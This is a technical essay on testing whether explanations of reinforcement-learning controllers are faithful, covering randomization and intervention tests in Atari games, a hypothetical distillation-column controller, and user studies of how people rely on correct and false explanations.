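All ten methods that Hedström and colleagues tested changed to some degree under randomization, so all of them pass a test that only requires the explanation to respond to the weights. Such a test still detects an occasional extreme case. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), one method's maps kept a rank correlation of about 1.00 after the researchers randomized the last three layers of an image classifier. The intact early layers could explain some of that similarity, but hardly all of it. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) avoids this problem by randomizing every weight. Across 100 images,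 its maps kept an average correlation of 0.28 with the originals, and the regions they selected overlapped by only about 4%.

### What a pass or a failure justifies

Passing the test shows that the display depends on the policy, but not that it identifies the right input. In the invented column, when both readings are 2, the conditional Shapley values for the learned rule $4C$ are 4 and 4. If random weights of 1 and −3 replace the learned ones, the values become −2 and −2. The values change with nearly every draw, so the method passes, but the two sensors always tie, and an operator could never learn which one moves the valve. A method with a labelling error would also pass. When Beechey and colleagues accidentally swapped a taxi's coordinates, the scores still depended fully on the policy but were attached to the wrong inputs.

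Even when a highlight is in the right place, its meaning can be unclear. *Interpretability in Action* (2024) reports that gradient maps of a program that plays Minecraft passed both the randomization test and a companion test from Adebayo and colleagues, which retrains the network on shuffled labels. When the program opened its empty inventory, the map still highlighted particular slots. The program may have been checking whether they were empty, but the map isn't enough to confirm that.

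A failure justifies rejecting a method only after the tester has ruled out other causes. The random network may still behave like the trained one, the similarity measure may reflect something fixed by the input, as with LIME's regions, or one reading may be so far from normal that it dominates under almost any weights. If the explanation still doesn't change over many draws and many states, it describes the input or the network's design rather than what the policy learned. It could still be correct by chance. For example, a display that always puts the analyser first would be correct for the rule $4C$.

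*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls randomization checks necessary but not sufficient. Given these exceptions, "necessary" is a little too strong unless the tester has shown that the random network should have a different explanation.

### From 7,056 pixels to a few sensors

Two unrelated rankings rarely have a correlation of exactly zero. For $n$ inputs without ties, Spearman's coefficient then has an average of 0 and, as MathWorld gives it, a variance of $1/(n-1)$. Its standard deviation is therefore

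$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-1}}$$

An 84 × 84 game frame has 7,056 pixels. If their scores were independent, the correlation between two unrelated saliency maps would have a standard deviation of about 0.01. Neighbouring pixels in a real map have similar scores, so the true standard deviation is larger. For maps made from 256 blurred spots, it is at least 0.06. A correlation of 0.3 between two such maps is still unlikely to be due to chance.

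| Inputs | Chance spread of one comparison | Random networks needed to bring the spread down to 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 7,056 independent pixels | 0.01 | 1 |
| 22 sensors | 0.22 | 20 |
| 12 sensors | 0.30 | 37 |
| 5 sensors | 0.50 | 100 |

With 22 sensors, the number of inputs in the grinding-roll work, two unrelated rankings will have a correlation above 0.4 or below -0.4 about one time in twenty. The bell curve is a poor approximation for very few sensors, and SciPy's *Spearman correlation coefficient* suggests comparing the result with those from every possible ordering instead. Five sensors have 120 orderings, and 14 of them have a correlation of 0.7 or more with any given ranking. A display unrelated to the policy's weights could therefore look suspiciously stable or reassuringly changeable by chance, so one comparison on a few sensors is weak evidence.

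Averaging over many states, as the Atari benchmark did, may not help much. A linear controller has the same gradient in every state, so every state gives the same comparison. A neural controller's gradient varies between states, but states a minute apart on a steady plant are nearly identical and add little information. The tester also needs fresh random weights. With $R$ independent draws, the spread in a single state falls to $1/\sqrt{R(n-1)}$, which gives the last column of the table. For a network with a dozen inputs, even a hundred draws take very little computation. However, the tester needs access to the weights, which a vendor may be unwilling to give. Yokogawa's algorithm appears from its name to be a kernel method, in which case the tester would randomize the learned coefficients instead of the weights.

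Averaging over more states and draws can't remove a bias in the measure itself. The Atari benchmark took the absolute value of each similarity, so even unrelated rankings of $n$ inputs have a positive average, about $0.8/\sqrt{n-1}$. For the pixels this is 0.0095, close to the 0.0087 and 0.0093 that the researchers measured on random maps, and too small to matter. For 22 sensors it is 0.17, and for five sensors an exact count gives 0.42. A tester who used the same rule on a plant with five sensors might therefore conclude that a sound method had failed. The tester can avoid this by using the signed correlation or subtracting the chance average.

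Averaging also cannot correct for a sensor that dominates because of its units or normal range. More draws would only give a more precise estimate of a similarity that has nothing to do with learning.

With so few inputs, chosen weights are more informative than random ones. An engineer could load the rule $4C$ into the display software and then the rule $4T$. Marginal Shapley values would pass this check, but conditional ones would fail. For a neural controller, the engineer could adapt Yona and Greenfeld's designed tasks by training a policy on the plant simulator with one reading replaced by random noise. A well-trained policy would learn to ignore that reading, so the display should score the reading near zero. This tests whether the method can find a known answer in a similar policy, but the controller in service may have learned something else.

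## Changing the situation to test an explanation

An intervention test examines the deployed policy directly. The tester changes the situation, for instance by moving an object in a game or simulating an instrument fault, and compares the policy's response with the one the explanation implies.

### The picture and the game behind it

A video game keeps its state in memory, including the ball's position and which bricks remain, and draws each frame from that state. Blurring the ball in a frame doesn't change its position in memory, and it produces a picture the game would never draw. If the ball's position is changed in memory instead, the game draws a genuine frame of a different situation.

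In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) divide changes into three kinds. A *distortion*, such as a blur or a grey square, changes pixels but not the state of the game. A *semantics-preserving* intervention changes the state but keeps the concept the tester cares about. For example, flipping Breakout left to right moves the bricks, ball and paddle, but a tunnel through the bricks is still a tunnel. A *fat-hand* intervention changes the concept as well, usually by accident. For example, moving the player's character to test whether one enemy matters also changes the character's distance from every other enemy.

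On a plant, the sensor readings correspond to the frame and the column itself to the game. Overwriting a single reading reproduces a fault that can really occur, whereas nothing in Breakout blurs the ball. Overwriting a reading is therefore the right change for an operator who suspects an instrument. An engineer who wants to know how the controller would handle a heavier feed has to change the feed in a simulator and let every reading follow. That change would be fat-handed as a test of one instrument, because it moves the tray temperature and the analyser together. The valve would respond under the rule $4C$, and a tester watching only the temperature would wrongly attribute the response to the temperature.

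### Claims that could turn out false

An intervention can only refute a claim that predicts something. Atrey and colleagues recommend writing claims about saliency maps in a fixed form:

$$\{\text{concepts } X\}\ \text{are salient} \implies \text{the policy has learned } \{\text{representation } R\},\ \text{resulting in } \{\text{behaviour } B\}$$

For the invented column, someone might claim that the analyser is salient, that the policy has therefore learned to judge purity from it, and that the policy therefore opens the valve when the product is impure. The display supports only the first part. The other two are guesses about the policy, and a tester can check whether the policy behaves this way.

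Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers to see how researchers used saliency maps. They found 46 claims in 11 of the papers, all about Atari games. Forty of the claims explained the policy's behaviour, and only three came with any further experiment. Two of the experiments changed the game. In Ms. Pac-Man, researchers who suspected that a policy had memorized its route put an extra pellet beside the route, and the policy left it uneaten. In Space Invaders, they turned the enemy formation upside down, and the policy kept shooting from the left and failed to clear it. For the third claim, other researchers watched more games of Seaquest and confirmed that the policy's submarine mostly ran out of oxygen.

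Some of the remaining claims would be hard to test. One was that a policy had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. Another was that, close to its goal in a racing game, "the agent celebrates in advance". The survey is from 2019 and covers a small literature, so the figure of three in 46 shouldn't be taken as today's rate.

### Tunnels, scores and enemies

Atrey and colleagues then tested three claims of their own on policies trained for Breakout and for Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. They used ToyBox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets a tester set the game state directly. They made each saliency map with three methods: gradients, the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues, and object saliency, which paints over one object at a time.

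In Breakout, the tunnel through the bricks was bright on the saliency map, which suggested that the policy had learned to aim at tunnels. Atrey and colleagues tested this by sliding the whole wall of bricks sideways. A policy that aims at tunnels should treat the shifted tunnel much like the original, so they expected the map to change little. Instead, the tunnel became dimmer when the bricks moved left and brighter when they moved right. They also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, and the brightness still depended on where the objects were.

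In Amidar, the on-screen score was often as bright as the player's own character. One possible reason is that the game is deterministic, so a policy could use the score to look up where it is on a memorized route. Atrey and colleagues altered only the displayed score, in four ways:

- They reset it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps.
- They replaced it with a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps.
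- They fixed it at one value between 0 and 200 for the whole game.
- They started it at 3,000 and made it count down.

Each alteration was tested in 50 games of 1,000 steps. The total reward changed every time, usually because the player died early, while the brightness of the score on the saliency map hardly changed. For object saliency, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in brightness ranged from 0.041 to 0.274.

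Even the highest of these correlations accounts for less than 8% of the variance. In the text of the paper, Atrey and colleagues call the correlations insignificant for all but one alteration, but in the appendix only the fixed score has a p-value above 0.05. I wouldn't put much weight on either version, because the p-values are consistent with a calculation that treats 1,000 successive steps as independent observations, which they are not. Once a player had died, Atrey and colleagues also set the brightness to zero and froze the reward at its last value, which could produce some correlation by itself.

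The Amidar result is usually cited against saliency maps, but the map correctly marked the score as important, since changing the score did change how the policy played. This is the test needed for Pac-Man's score display, though Amidar is a different game and its policy was trained with a different algorithm. The map didn't show how the policy used the score. An attribution gives each region one number, and removing the score can change the output a lot whether the display shows 40 or 3,000.

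The experiment's results are also consistent with a memorized route, since a policy that uses the score to track its progress along the route should lose its place when the score is wrong. But a score that counts down from 3,000 is so unusual that it might disrupt the network in the same way as a grey square. A better test would display the score from a slightly later point in the game and check whether the policy makes the moves for that point.

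The last claim was based on Atrey and colleagues' observation that enemies seemed to get brighter as they approached the player, as if the policy had learned to detect nearby danger. They measured distance and brightness over 1,000 frames of ordinary play and, using object saliency, found little relation between the two. (The paper prints a correlation of −0.298 for one of the five enemies, but this is probably a typo, because the p-value beside it, 0.35, fits −0.03. Another enemy had a correlation of −0.275.) They then moved enemies closer and farther away, and every correlation was between −0.07 and 0.04.

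With the blurring method, all five enemies had correlations between −0.19 and −0.32 in ordinary play, so nearer enemies did tend to be somewhat brighter, although Atrey and colleagues treat this result as showing no correlation. After the enemies were moved by hand, only one still had a clear correlation in that direction, at −0.13. Presumably something else that changes as enemies approach, such as the player's position in the maze, had caused most of the pattern, and watching more games could not have revealed this.

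### When the map changes with the tunnel

The Breakout test is based on the assumption that a good policy responds to a tunnel the same way wherever it is. Atrey and colleagues openly state that a learned policy should be "semantically invariant" when someone alters the game. But policies often lack this property. Suppose the policy only ever dug tunnels near one edge and learned to send the ball up that side whenever there was a gap there. It would not respond to a gap elsewhere, so a faithful saliency map should dim at the tunnel when the wall moves.

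To find out whether the map is at fault, the tester also has to record what the policy does.

| After the tunnel moves | The policy aims at the new position | The policy does not aim at it |
|---|---|---|
| The tunnel stays bright | Consistent with a faithful map | The map is misleading |
| The tunnel goes dim | The map is misleading | Consistent with a faithful map, and the policy never learned to aim at tunnels in general |

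In Breakout, Atrey and colleagues compared only the saliency maps, so their test shows whether the map changed but not whether the agent's actions did. The enemy test also didn't check the player's moves. If moving an enemy closer doesn't change those moves, a map that ignores distance is correct, and the only mistake was the viewer's impression that nearby enemies looked brighter.

A wrong hypothesis can come from the saliency map or from its reader, as *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* noted, and these experiments point more clearly to the reader. That is still a serious problem in a control room, where the operator is the reader. Atrey and colleagues recommend treating saliency maps as exploratory tools for generating hypotheses, which someone then has to test. Their evidence supports this advice better than it supports the stronger claim that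 the maps were false.

### The opponent's paddle in Pong

In Pong, the game moves the opponent's paddle towards the ball's height. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) recorded both heights over 100,000 frames of random play and found a correlation of 99.6%. A policy can therefore return the ball using the position of the opponent's paddle instead of the ball's, much as the controller of the invented column could use either of two readings.

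They discovered the shortcut in a human-readable policy, a decision tree that used the positions of the objects. The tree chose its moves by the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. They then tested ordinary neural policies, which had outscored the opponent by an average of 16.4 points in the original game. When the opponent was invisible but still playing, these policies fell to the level of random play. Their saliency maps had highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would hope from a competent player.

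An invisible opponent is an off-distribution input, and a network might fail on it for reasons unrelated to any shortcut. Delfosse and colleagues showed that a policy trained without any information about the opponent could play both versions of the game. The change therefore didn't make the game too hard, but the network may still have failed because the missing paddle made the input unfamiliar.

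A variant that keeps the opponent on the screen gives stronger evidence. In *HackAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) changed the game's memory so that the opponent stops after returning the ball and moves again only once the policy has hit it back. Every object looks normal, but while the ball approaches the policy's paddle, the opponent's height no longer follows it. The score of their policies, which were trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), dropped from 16.0 to −12.6.

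| Change to the game | Policy, original game | Same policy, changed game | Policy trained on the changed game | People, original game | People, changed game | Random play, changed game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stops after its shot | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 | −12.2 | −20.1 |
| Freeway: all cars have one colour | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7 | 29.3 | 0 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 | 12,200 | 0 |

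In Pong, the policy lost about four fifths of its margin over random play. A policy trained on the changed game scored 18.1, and the few people who tried both versions did about equally poorly on each, so the change had not made the game harder. The original policy still did better than random, perhaps because it made some use of the ball. It could also have kept using the opponent, which stops where it hit the ball, so its position roughly indicates the ball's height.

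Even this variant shows the policy combinations of positions that were rare in training, but any test of this shortcut will do that. Stopping the opponent at least keeps everything else normal, while making it invisible does not.

*Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) had already described much the same shortcut in a custom version of Pong, although Delfosse and colleagues call it "previously unknown". Policies trained against an opponent that always tracked the ball often won with the full 21 points. Against a person, or an opponent that tracked the ball only part of the time, they did no better than random moves. The 2021 work suggested the same cause, that the policies were using the opponent's paddle to locate the ball.

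Delfosse and colleagues say their results call into question both the faithfulness and the granularity of methods that produce such maps. I think the complaint about granularity is better supported. The maps marked the opponent's paddle, and the policies did depend on it. The mark on the ball may have been false or exaggerated, which a tester could check by moving the ball while holding both paddles still and seeing whether the policy's next move changes. But viewers drew the wrong conclusion mainly because a policy that follows the ball and one that follows the opponent could both produce a map with three bright objects.

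### Making the game easier

A drop in score after a change might mean only that the new task is harder. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) therefore concentrated on changes that make games easier or keep them equally difficult. They tested policies from several training algorithms on about 30 variants of 17 Atari games. In one variant of Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a road, all the cars stand still. In a Space Invaders variant, the shields move sideways by as little as one pixel. Every kind of policy did worse overall on the variants, although the kind trained with the IMPALA algorithm still averaged above the human level.

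Blüml and colleagues also recruited 128 people. Each person practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, then spent 15 minutes playing the original and 15 minutes playing a variant. People kept up their scores on many of the variants. The researchers conclude that policies systematically rely on shortcuts, and that only altering the environment exposes this explicitly, because a saliency map doesn't show the reasoning behind a choice.

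The general conclusion is somewhat stronger than the scores support, as the Kangaroo row in the table shows. The player can earn points by punching monkeys or by climbing to rescue a baby kangaroo, and PPO policies tend to settle for punching. Without monkeys they score zero, as does a policy trained from scratch on that version. People found the new version far easier. The policies' zero shows that they had never learned to climb, but it is little evidence of which parts of the picture they had been using. In Pong and Freeway, by contrast, a policy trained on the variant did well, so the original policy's drop in score must come from something it learned in the original game.

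An engineer could also make a plant controller's task easier in a simulator by holding the feed steady or removing all instrument noise. If the controller then did worse, the cause could not be a harder task, and the engineer would have a reason to look for a shortcut. To find it, the engineer would have to change one input at a time.

### A planted cue

The best evidence that saliency maps can expose a bad policy comes from an experiment in which Greydanus and colleagues deliberately introduced the fault. At the top of each game frame, they added a row of "hint pixels" whose brightness encoded the move that a strong expert policy was most likely to make. They used supervised imitation rather than reinforcement learning to train one set of policies to predict the expert's choices from these frames, and a control set to do the same from frames with random hints. Only the first set could do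 well by copying the hinted move instead of using the rest of the frame.

After three million frames, both kinds of policy played at or above human level, and the researchers couldn't tell them apart by watching. The saliency maps clearly distinguished them in all three games tested, because the maps of the policies with useful hints highlighted the hint pixels.

Greydanus and colleagues then showed 31 students videos of one policy of each kind playing Breakout, first without saliency maps and then with them.

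| Which policy has the more robust strategy? | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| The control policy (correct) | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| The policy that copied hints | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

Before seeing the maps, 67.7% of the students said the copying policy mainly used the ball, and afterwards 67.7% said it mainly used the hint pixels. So the maps moved many students toward the right answer. However, the gain on the first question was only seven students, and about four in ten still failed to pick the control policy. Every student also saw the plain videos first, so a second viewing may account for part of the change. A comparison group that watched the plain videos twice would have shown how much.

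As a test of the method, the planted cue has an advantage over the Amidar and Breakout cases because the researchers had good reason to think they knew the right answer beforehand. They could have strengthened the test further by scrambling the hints after training to confirm that the copying policy failed.

It is less clear how far the result applies to cues that nobody planted. Hint pixels sit outside the playing area, where no sensible player would look, so a bright spot there is suspicious even to a student who has never studied the game. In Pong, the maps also highlighted the misleading cue, but nobody was alarmed because a good player might well watch the opponent, so the cue did not look out of place.

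Shortcuts in real training tend to be like the one in Pong, because the policy picks up something that correlates with success. *HackAtari* cites another case, CoinRun, where the coin always lay at the end of the level during training and policies learned to run to the end instead of to the coin. On a plant, a display would probably expose a controller that relied on the clock or on a sensor from an unrelated unit. It would be much less likely to expose one that relied on the tray temperature when everyone assumed it used the analyser, since engineers would find either input plausible.

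### Watching attention form during training

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, respond to the criticism that people read unsupported stories into saliency maps. They make their maps mainly with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network and divides it among the inputs. They add up a map's scores over each object, such as the ball or the bricks, and average the totals over a fixed set of 50 frames. This gives a profile of how much of the policy's "attention" each object receives, which they track through training. Because the frames stay the same, any change in the profile must come from changes in the network's weights.

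Beylier and colleagues note that such a profile can't establish by itself that a policy uses an object, so they also intervened. In Breakout, they compared four training algorithms with ten policies each. Two of the algorithms, deep Q-networks (DQN) and a variant called QR-DQN, ended with about 60% of their attention on the bricks, against about 20% for PPO and another algorithm, A2C. The researchers then changed the colour of the bricks and measured the relative change in reward:

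$$\Delta r = \frac{r_{\text{changed}} - r_{\text{original}}}{r_{\text{original}}}$$

$\Delta r$ approached −1 for the first two algorithms, meaning their policies scored almost nothing, but stayed near 0 for PPO and A2C. As a control, the researchers recoloured the score display and the wall above it, which together cover a similar number of pixels. No algorithm's policies did noticeably worse.

This is much better evidence than a map and a story. The profile implied which policies would suffer and which change would hurt them, and both implications were correct. But the comparison is rather coarse, because it only sets two algorithms against two others. DQN and QR-DQN both train on stored past experience. Beylier and colleagues think this partly explains their attention to the bricks, but it might also make policies fragile for some other reason. Comparing policies trained with the same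 algorithm would help separate these explanations, by showing whether those with more attention on the bricks lose more reward.

Beylier and colleagues' second experiment used a custom Pong with two balls. In one version only the first ball earned rewards, while in the other hitting the second ball also earned a reward. After training, they put 20 policies from each version through 100 trials in which the paddle could reach either ball but not both. The policies mostly went for the ball that had received more attention, and swapping the balls' colours did not change this preference. Policies trained with a second ball that earned no reward still gave it some attention and sometimes chased it.

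The third experiment is the closest to a plant, because some of the inputs were plain numbers instead of pixels. A simulated arm with 26 muscles had to press whichever of four buttons matched a colour on a screen. The policy received an image and readings of the arm's joints and muscles, and the profile gave more weight to the readings. Beylier and colleagues suspected that the policy had memorized where the buttons were. They trained new policies with buttons that moved by 10 cm, and these policies gave more attention to the buttons.

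That comparison is consistent with the suspicion but doesn't test it, because it involves different policies. The intervention test would have been to train a policy with fixed buttons and then move them. If the arm had kept reaching for the old positions, the profile would have been right.

The 2024 and 2025 experiments supply much of what was missing in 2019. Researchers now have ready-made variants of dozens of games, controls for difficulty, and at least one study in which attribution scores pointed to a failure that an intervention then confirmed. Nearly all of this work still concerns games and simulations.

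### An intervention test on the column

The invented column's controller might have learned $4C$, $2T + 2C$ or $4T$. To run such a test, a tester could connect the controller to a simulator with both readings on target, add one unit to the analyser's reading and let the controller run. The false reading indicates that the column needs more steam. Assuming that the column settles, each rule keeps moving the valve until its formula gives zero.

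| Rule the policy learned | First valve move | Tray temperature once settled | Analyser reading once settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4C$ | 4 | −1 | 0 |
| $2T + 2C$ | 2 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| $4T$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The three rules had identical training records and identical conditional Shapley values, but they can be distinguished by simulating one fault. If a display ranked the tray temperature first, that would imply that the controller's first move would be zero or small, so a move of 4 would refute the display. The tester only needs the vendor's permission to run the controller on altered readings.

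The first move is the fairer test of an explanation of one action, because by the second move the column has already responded to the first and the controller is reacting to a new situation. A total reward over 1,000 steps, as in the Amidar test, combines many such reactions, so it shows that something matters but not at which step. The settled values matter more to an operator taking over, who under the rule $4C$ would find an analyser that reads exactly on target and a column with too much steam.

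Intervention tests can also expose a policy that uses the right reading in a strange way, such as the one that learned to open the valve whenever the analyser's reading stopped changing. Adding one unit to the reading while it continues to vary normally has no effect on the valve, so the policy cannot be responding to composition. Freezing the reading makes the valve open, but the tester has to think of trying this, just as somebody had to think of stopping the opponent in Pong.

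A standard list of faults would make this depend less on luck. With four faults per instrument (reading high, reading low, sticking and lagging), twelve instruments need 48 runs, and testing every pair of instruments with every combination of faults takes another 1,056. A controller that remembers past readings must be restarted for each run, because Atrey and colleagues warn that repeated interventions work badly on policies that can remember earlier ones. The settled values are only as accurate as the simulator, but a tester can trust the first move even when the simulator is poor, because that move depends only on the policy and the readings it receives.

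## How people use explanations that may be wrong

An intervention test can show that a display ranks the wrong sensor first, but not how an operator will use the ranking. Experiments on how people use explanations mostly involve tasks unlike those in a control room, and they often fail to distinguish three errors: wrong advice or actions, explanations that are false about the world, and explanations that misdescribe the system that gave the advice.

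### Three errors that can occur separately

In the invented column, the controller sets the valve using the analyser reading, not the tray temperature. Suppose the column is running cold, both instruments show it, and the controller opens the valve. If the reason displayed on the screen is "the tray is cold", the operator will believe that the controller acted on the tray temperature. The tray is in fact cold and the action is right, so nothing in the plant contradicts the explanation. The false belief matters only later, when the analyser drifts and the operator assumes that the controller is still using the tray temperature.

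The table gives five of the eight possible combinations.

| Column and valve | Reason on the screen | True of the column? | True of the controller? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold column, valve rightly opens | "The product is impure" | Yes | Yes, it responds to the analyser |
| Cold column, valve rightly opens | "The tray is cold" | Yes | No |
| Cold column, valve rightly opens | "The steam pressure is low" (it is normal) | No | No |
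| Normal column, drifting analyser, valve wrongly opens | "The product is impure" | No | Yes, it responds to the analyser |
| Normal column, drifting analyser, valve wrongly opens | "The tray is cold" | No | No |

Few experiments vary whether an explanation is true of the system. Lakkaraju and Bastani ran one that did. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports that people in their study trusted the same biased model almost ten times more with misleading explanations than with truthful ones that revealed its bias. This is direct evidence that an unfaithful explanation can change people's attitude to a system. But the study compared hiding a serious fault with revealing it, so much of the gap may come from the truthful explanations lowering trust. It also measured stated trust, which is different from an operating decision such as whether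 to open a valve.

### What people learned about game-playing policies

User studies of reinforcement-learning explanations mostly take faithfulness for granted and ask whether people understand the policy better. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, recruited 124 people without AI training to watch a policy play a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decision points, the policy had to attack one of four quadrants of a map. Participants predicted its target, and only then saw its choice and whatever explanation their group received. One group got saliency maps, one got "reward bars", one got both and one got neither. Reward bars split a Q-value by kind of reward:

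$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{c} Q_c(s,a)$$

Each $Q_c$ counts one kind of reward, such as rewards for destroying an enemy fort or penalties for damaging a friendly one. To make the maps, the researchers changed one property of the objects at a time, for instance turning a friend into an enemy, and recorded how much each bar changed.

At the end, participants described how the policy worked, and the researchers graded the descriptions. Only the group that saw both explanations scored significantly higher than the group that saw neither (p = 0.005). The bars probably helped more than the maps, because people who saw bars, with or without maps, scored significantly higher than people who didn't, while the same comparison for maps was not significant.

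The predictions were less encouraging. On three of the 14 decisions, the group with both explanations predicted worst and the group with neither predicted best. On two others, where the policy's choice was surprising, no group beat random guessing. The extra time people took with both explanations was also more than the sum of the extra times for maps and for bars. They ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined, although they had at least eight minutes per decision.

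Eight participants, all of whom had seen reward bars, noticed that the policy predicted penalties for attacking its own side even when it was attacking an enemy. In play, it seemed never to attack a friend if it had a choice. During training, however, it had sometimes acted at random and hit friendly units, and its Q-values still accounted for such accidents. The bars faithfully showed the network's estimates, but those estimates were wrong about the game, so the eight participants learned of a real flaw from the bars.

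Anderson and colleagues considered their explanations sound because they had not simplified them, but they didn't test or vary the explanations' soundness. They also told participants that a saliency map was "like where the eyeballs of the AI fall", which is not what their method measures. That description could easily lead a viewer to draw a false conclusion from an accurate map.

In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (Iyer, Li and colleagues, 2018), 40 people watched clips of a policy playing Ms. Pac-Man and predicted its next move. Before answering, half saw three stills from the end of the clip and half saw saliency maps of the same frames. The maps lacked the maze walls and made objects hard to identify. The map group was right 58.0% of the time and the other group 56.5%, not a significant difference, so the maps helped about as much as a second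 look at the game. The maps helped more in a few cases. In one, 60% of the map group correctly predicted that Pac-Man would continue down towards some pellets, while 75% of the other group expected a turn towards a cherry.

The maps may have been the wrong kind for this task because they measure changes in the chosen action's Q-value, whether or not the agent would choose a different action.

A second task in the same study came close to testing whether people notice an untrue explanation. Participants watched a clip and then judged whether the maps they were shown belonged to it. Half the time, the maps came from a different clip, in which Pac-Man was in the same part of the maze but moved differently. Participants were right 61.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An unfaithful map of the correct clip would presumably be harder to catch, because every object in it would be in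 the right place.

Counterfactual explanations may be easier to use. In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) report that earlier studies found end users struggled with saliency maps of game-playing policies. Their program redraws a Pac-Man frame, changing as little as possible, so that the policy would choose a different action. If the redrawn frame has no ghost and the policy now takes the short route, the ghost was probably the reason it took a detour in the original. They trained three policies with different rewards, and people who saw the redrawn frames did best at working out each policy's goal.

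Anyone can test such a frame by feeding it to the policy and checking which action the policy chooses. Huber and colleagues tested an older method by Olson and colleagues this way and found that its frames didn't reliably produce the intended action. Yet the older method's frames had helped people identify a policy that couldn't see one of the objects in Space Invaders, because that object stayed the same while others changed. People reached this correct conclusion from a pattern across many frames, even if some of the frames were false.

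People who can predict what a policy will do may still make poor decisions with its help. Buçinca and colleagues had people work with a simulated AI that judged the fat content of meals. Participants who had to predict the AI's verdict preferred and trusted explanations that showed similar meals. Those who had to judge the meals themselves preferred and trusted lists of ingredients, even though they caught more of the AI's errors when shown similar meals. An operator's report that a display is clear and trustworthy is therefore weak evidence that the display will help in a takeover.

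### False reasons for correct answers

Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Be Fooled*, studied correct advice with false explanations. They asked 160 people to classify photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. Participants classified six buildings alone, then twelve with whatever help their group received, then another six alone. The help came from GPT-4o, a large language model, and its answers were always correct. One group also received correct explanations. Another received explanations that described features of the wrong style, and the researchers made sure that the mistake was not obvious at a glance.

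| Help received (40 people each) | Twelve buildings with help | Six buildings afterwards | Change since the first six | Score for describing the styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% | −2.9 points | 57.2% |
| Answers only | 87.9% | 65.4% | +13.8 points | 62.4% |
| Answers and correct explanations | 92.5% | 72.5% | +13.7 points | 60.0% |
| Answers and false explanations | 86.0% | 63.3% | +11.2 points | 54.6% |

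While they were receiving help, people given false explanations did worse than people given correct ones (p = 0.021). The gap was 6.5 points, which is less than one building in twelve. Those given false explanations did not do significantly worse than people who saw only the answers, so they mostly missed out on the benefit of correct explanations.

Spitzer and colleagues also conclude that false explanations impair people's performance after the help ends, but their evidence for this is weak. On the last six buildings, the group that had correct explanations scored 9.2 points higher than the group that had false ones, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.085). Most of the gap also existed before anyone got help. Subtracting each group's gain from its final score gives 58.8% and 52.1% on the first six buildings, a difference of 6.7 points. The researchers also point out that the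 false-explanation group's scores fell steeply once the help stopped, by about 13 points more than those of the group without AI. But scores fell almost as much among people who had seen only the AI's answers, so the drop mainly reflects the loss of answers that were always right.

The descriptions of the styles are better evidence that people formed a wrong mental model. People who had seen false explanations described the styles significantly worse than people who had seen only answers (p = 0.046 after correction for multiple comparisons), but not significantly worse than people who had seen correct explanations. They seem to have absorbed some false ideas about architecture, but there is little sign that these ideas made them classify worse.

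The errors studied here were false claims about buildings. The researchers prompted GPT-4o to write both the correct and the incorrect explanations, and did not test whether even the correct ones described how it had reached its answers. By this standard, "the tray is cold" would count as a correct explanation whenever the tray was cold, even if a reading from a different instrument had led the policy to move the valve.

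The same difference affects how much expertise helps. Spitzer and colleagues cite a bird-identification experiment by Morrison and colleagues, in which incorrect explanations misled people without knowledge of birds into relying on the AI inappropriately. An experienced operator would probably notice a false statement about the column, but knowing the column helps less in spotting a false statement about the controller, especially one whose valve moves already surprise experienced staff.

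Wrong advice may affect people for longer than wrong explanations do. In a medical diagnosis task by Vicente and Matute, also cited by Spitzer and colleagues, people picked up an AI's pattern of errors, which impaired their own ability to do the task.

### Reasons that persuade

An explanation may make people more likely to accept advice simply by offering reasons, whatever those reasons are. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI that was right about 75% of the cars. Explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice that they rejected went from 40.0% to 37.7%, which was not a significant change. People became more accurate because they accepted more advice and most of it was right, but they did not get better at judging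 it. Even the best group was right only 66.9% of the time, and would have reached 75% by always agreeing with the AI.

Some participants could also see what the AI concluded from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone. They followed correct advice more often than the other participants (74.7% against 69.8%) but rejected wrong advice less often (35.8% against 41.9%). The effect appeared only when the two conclusions agreed. Mishra and colleagues had selected the cars so that the AI was right equally often whether or not the conclusions agreed, so agreement was no evidence that the advice was correct. Two attribution methods that rank the same sensor first might similarly reassure an operator, though this experiment didn't test that.

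Whether accepting more of the AI's advice helps people depends on how often the advice is right. In the car experiment, showing the separate conclusions raised people's accuracy by 4.9 points when the advice was correct and lowered it by 6.1 points when it was wrong. If those figures held elsewhere, showing the conclusions would reduce overall accuracy whenever the AI was right less than about 55% of the time. A controller may well be that unreliable shortly before a forced takeover, even if it is nearly always right over the year.

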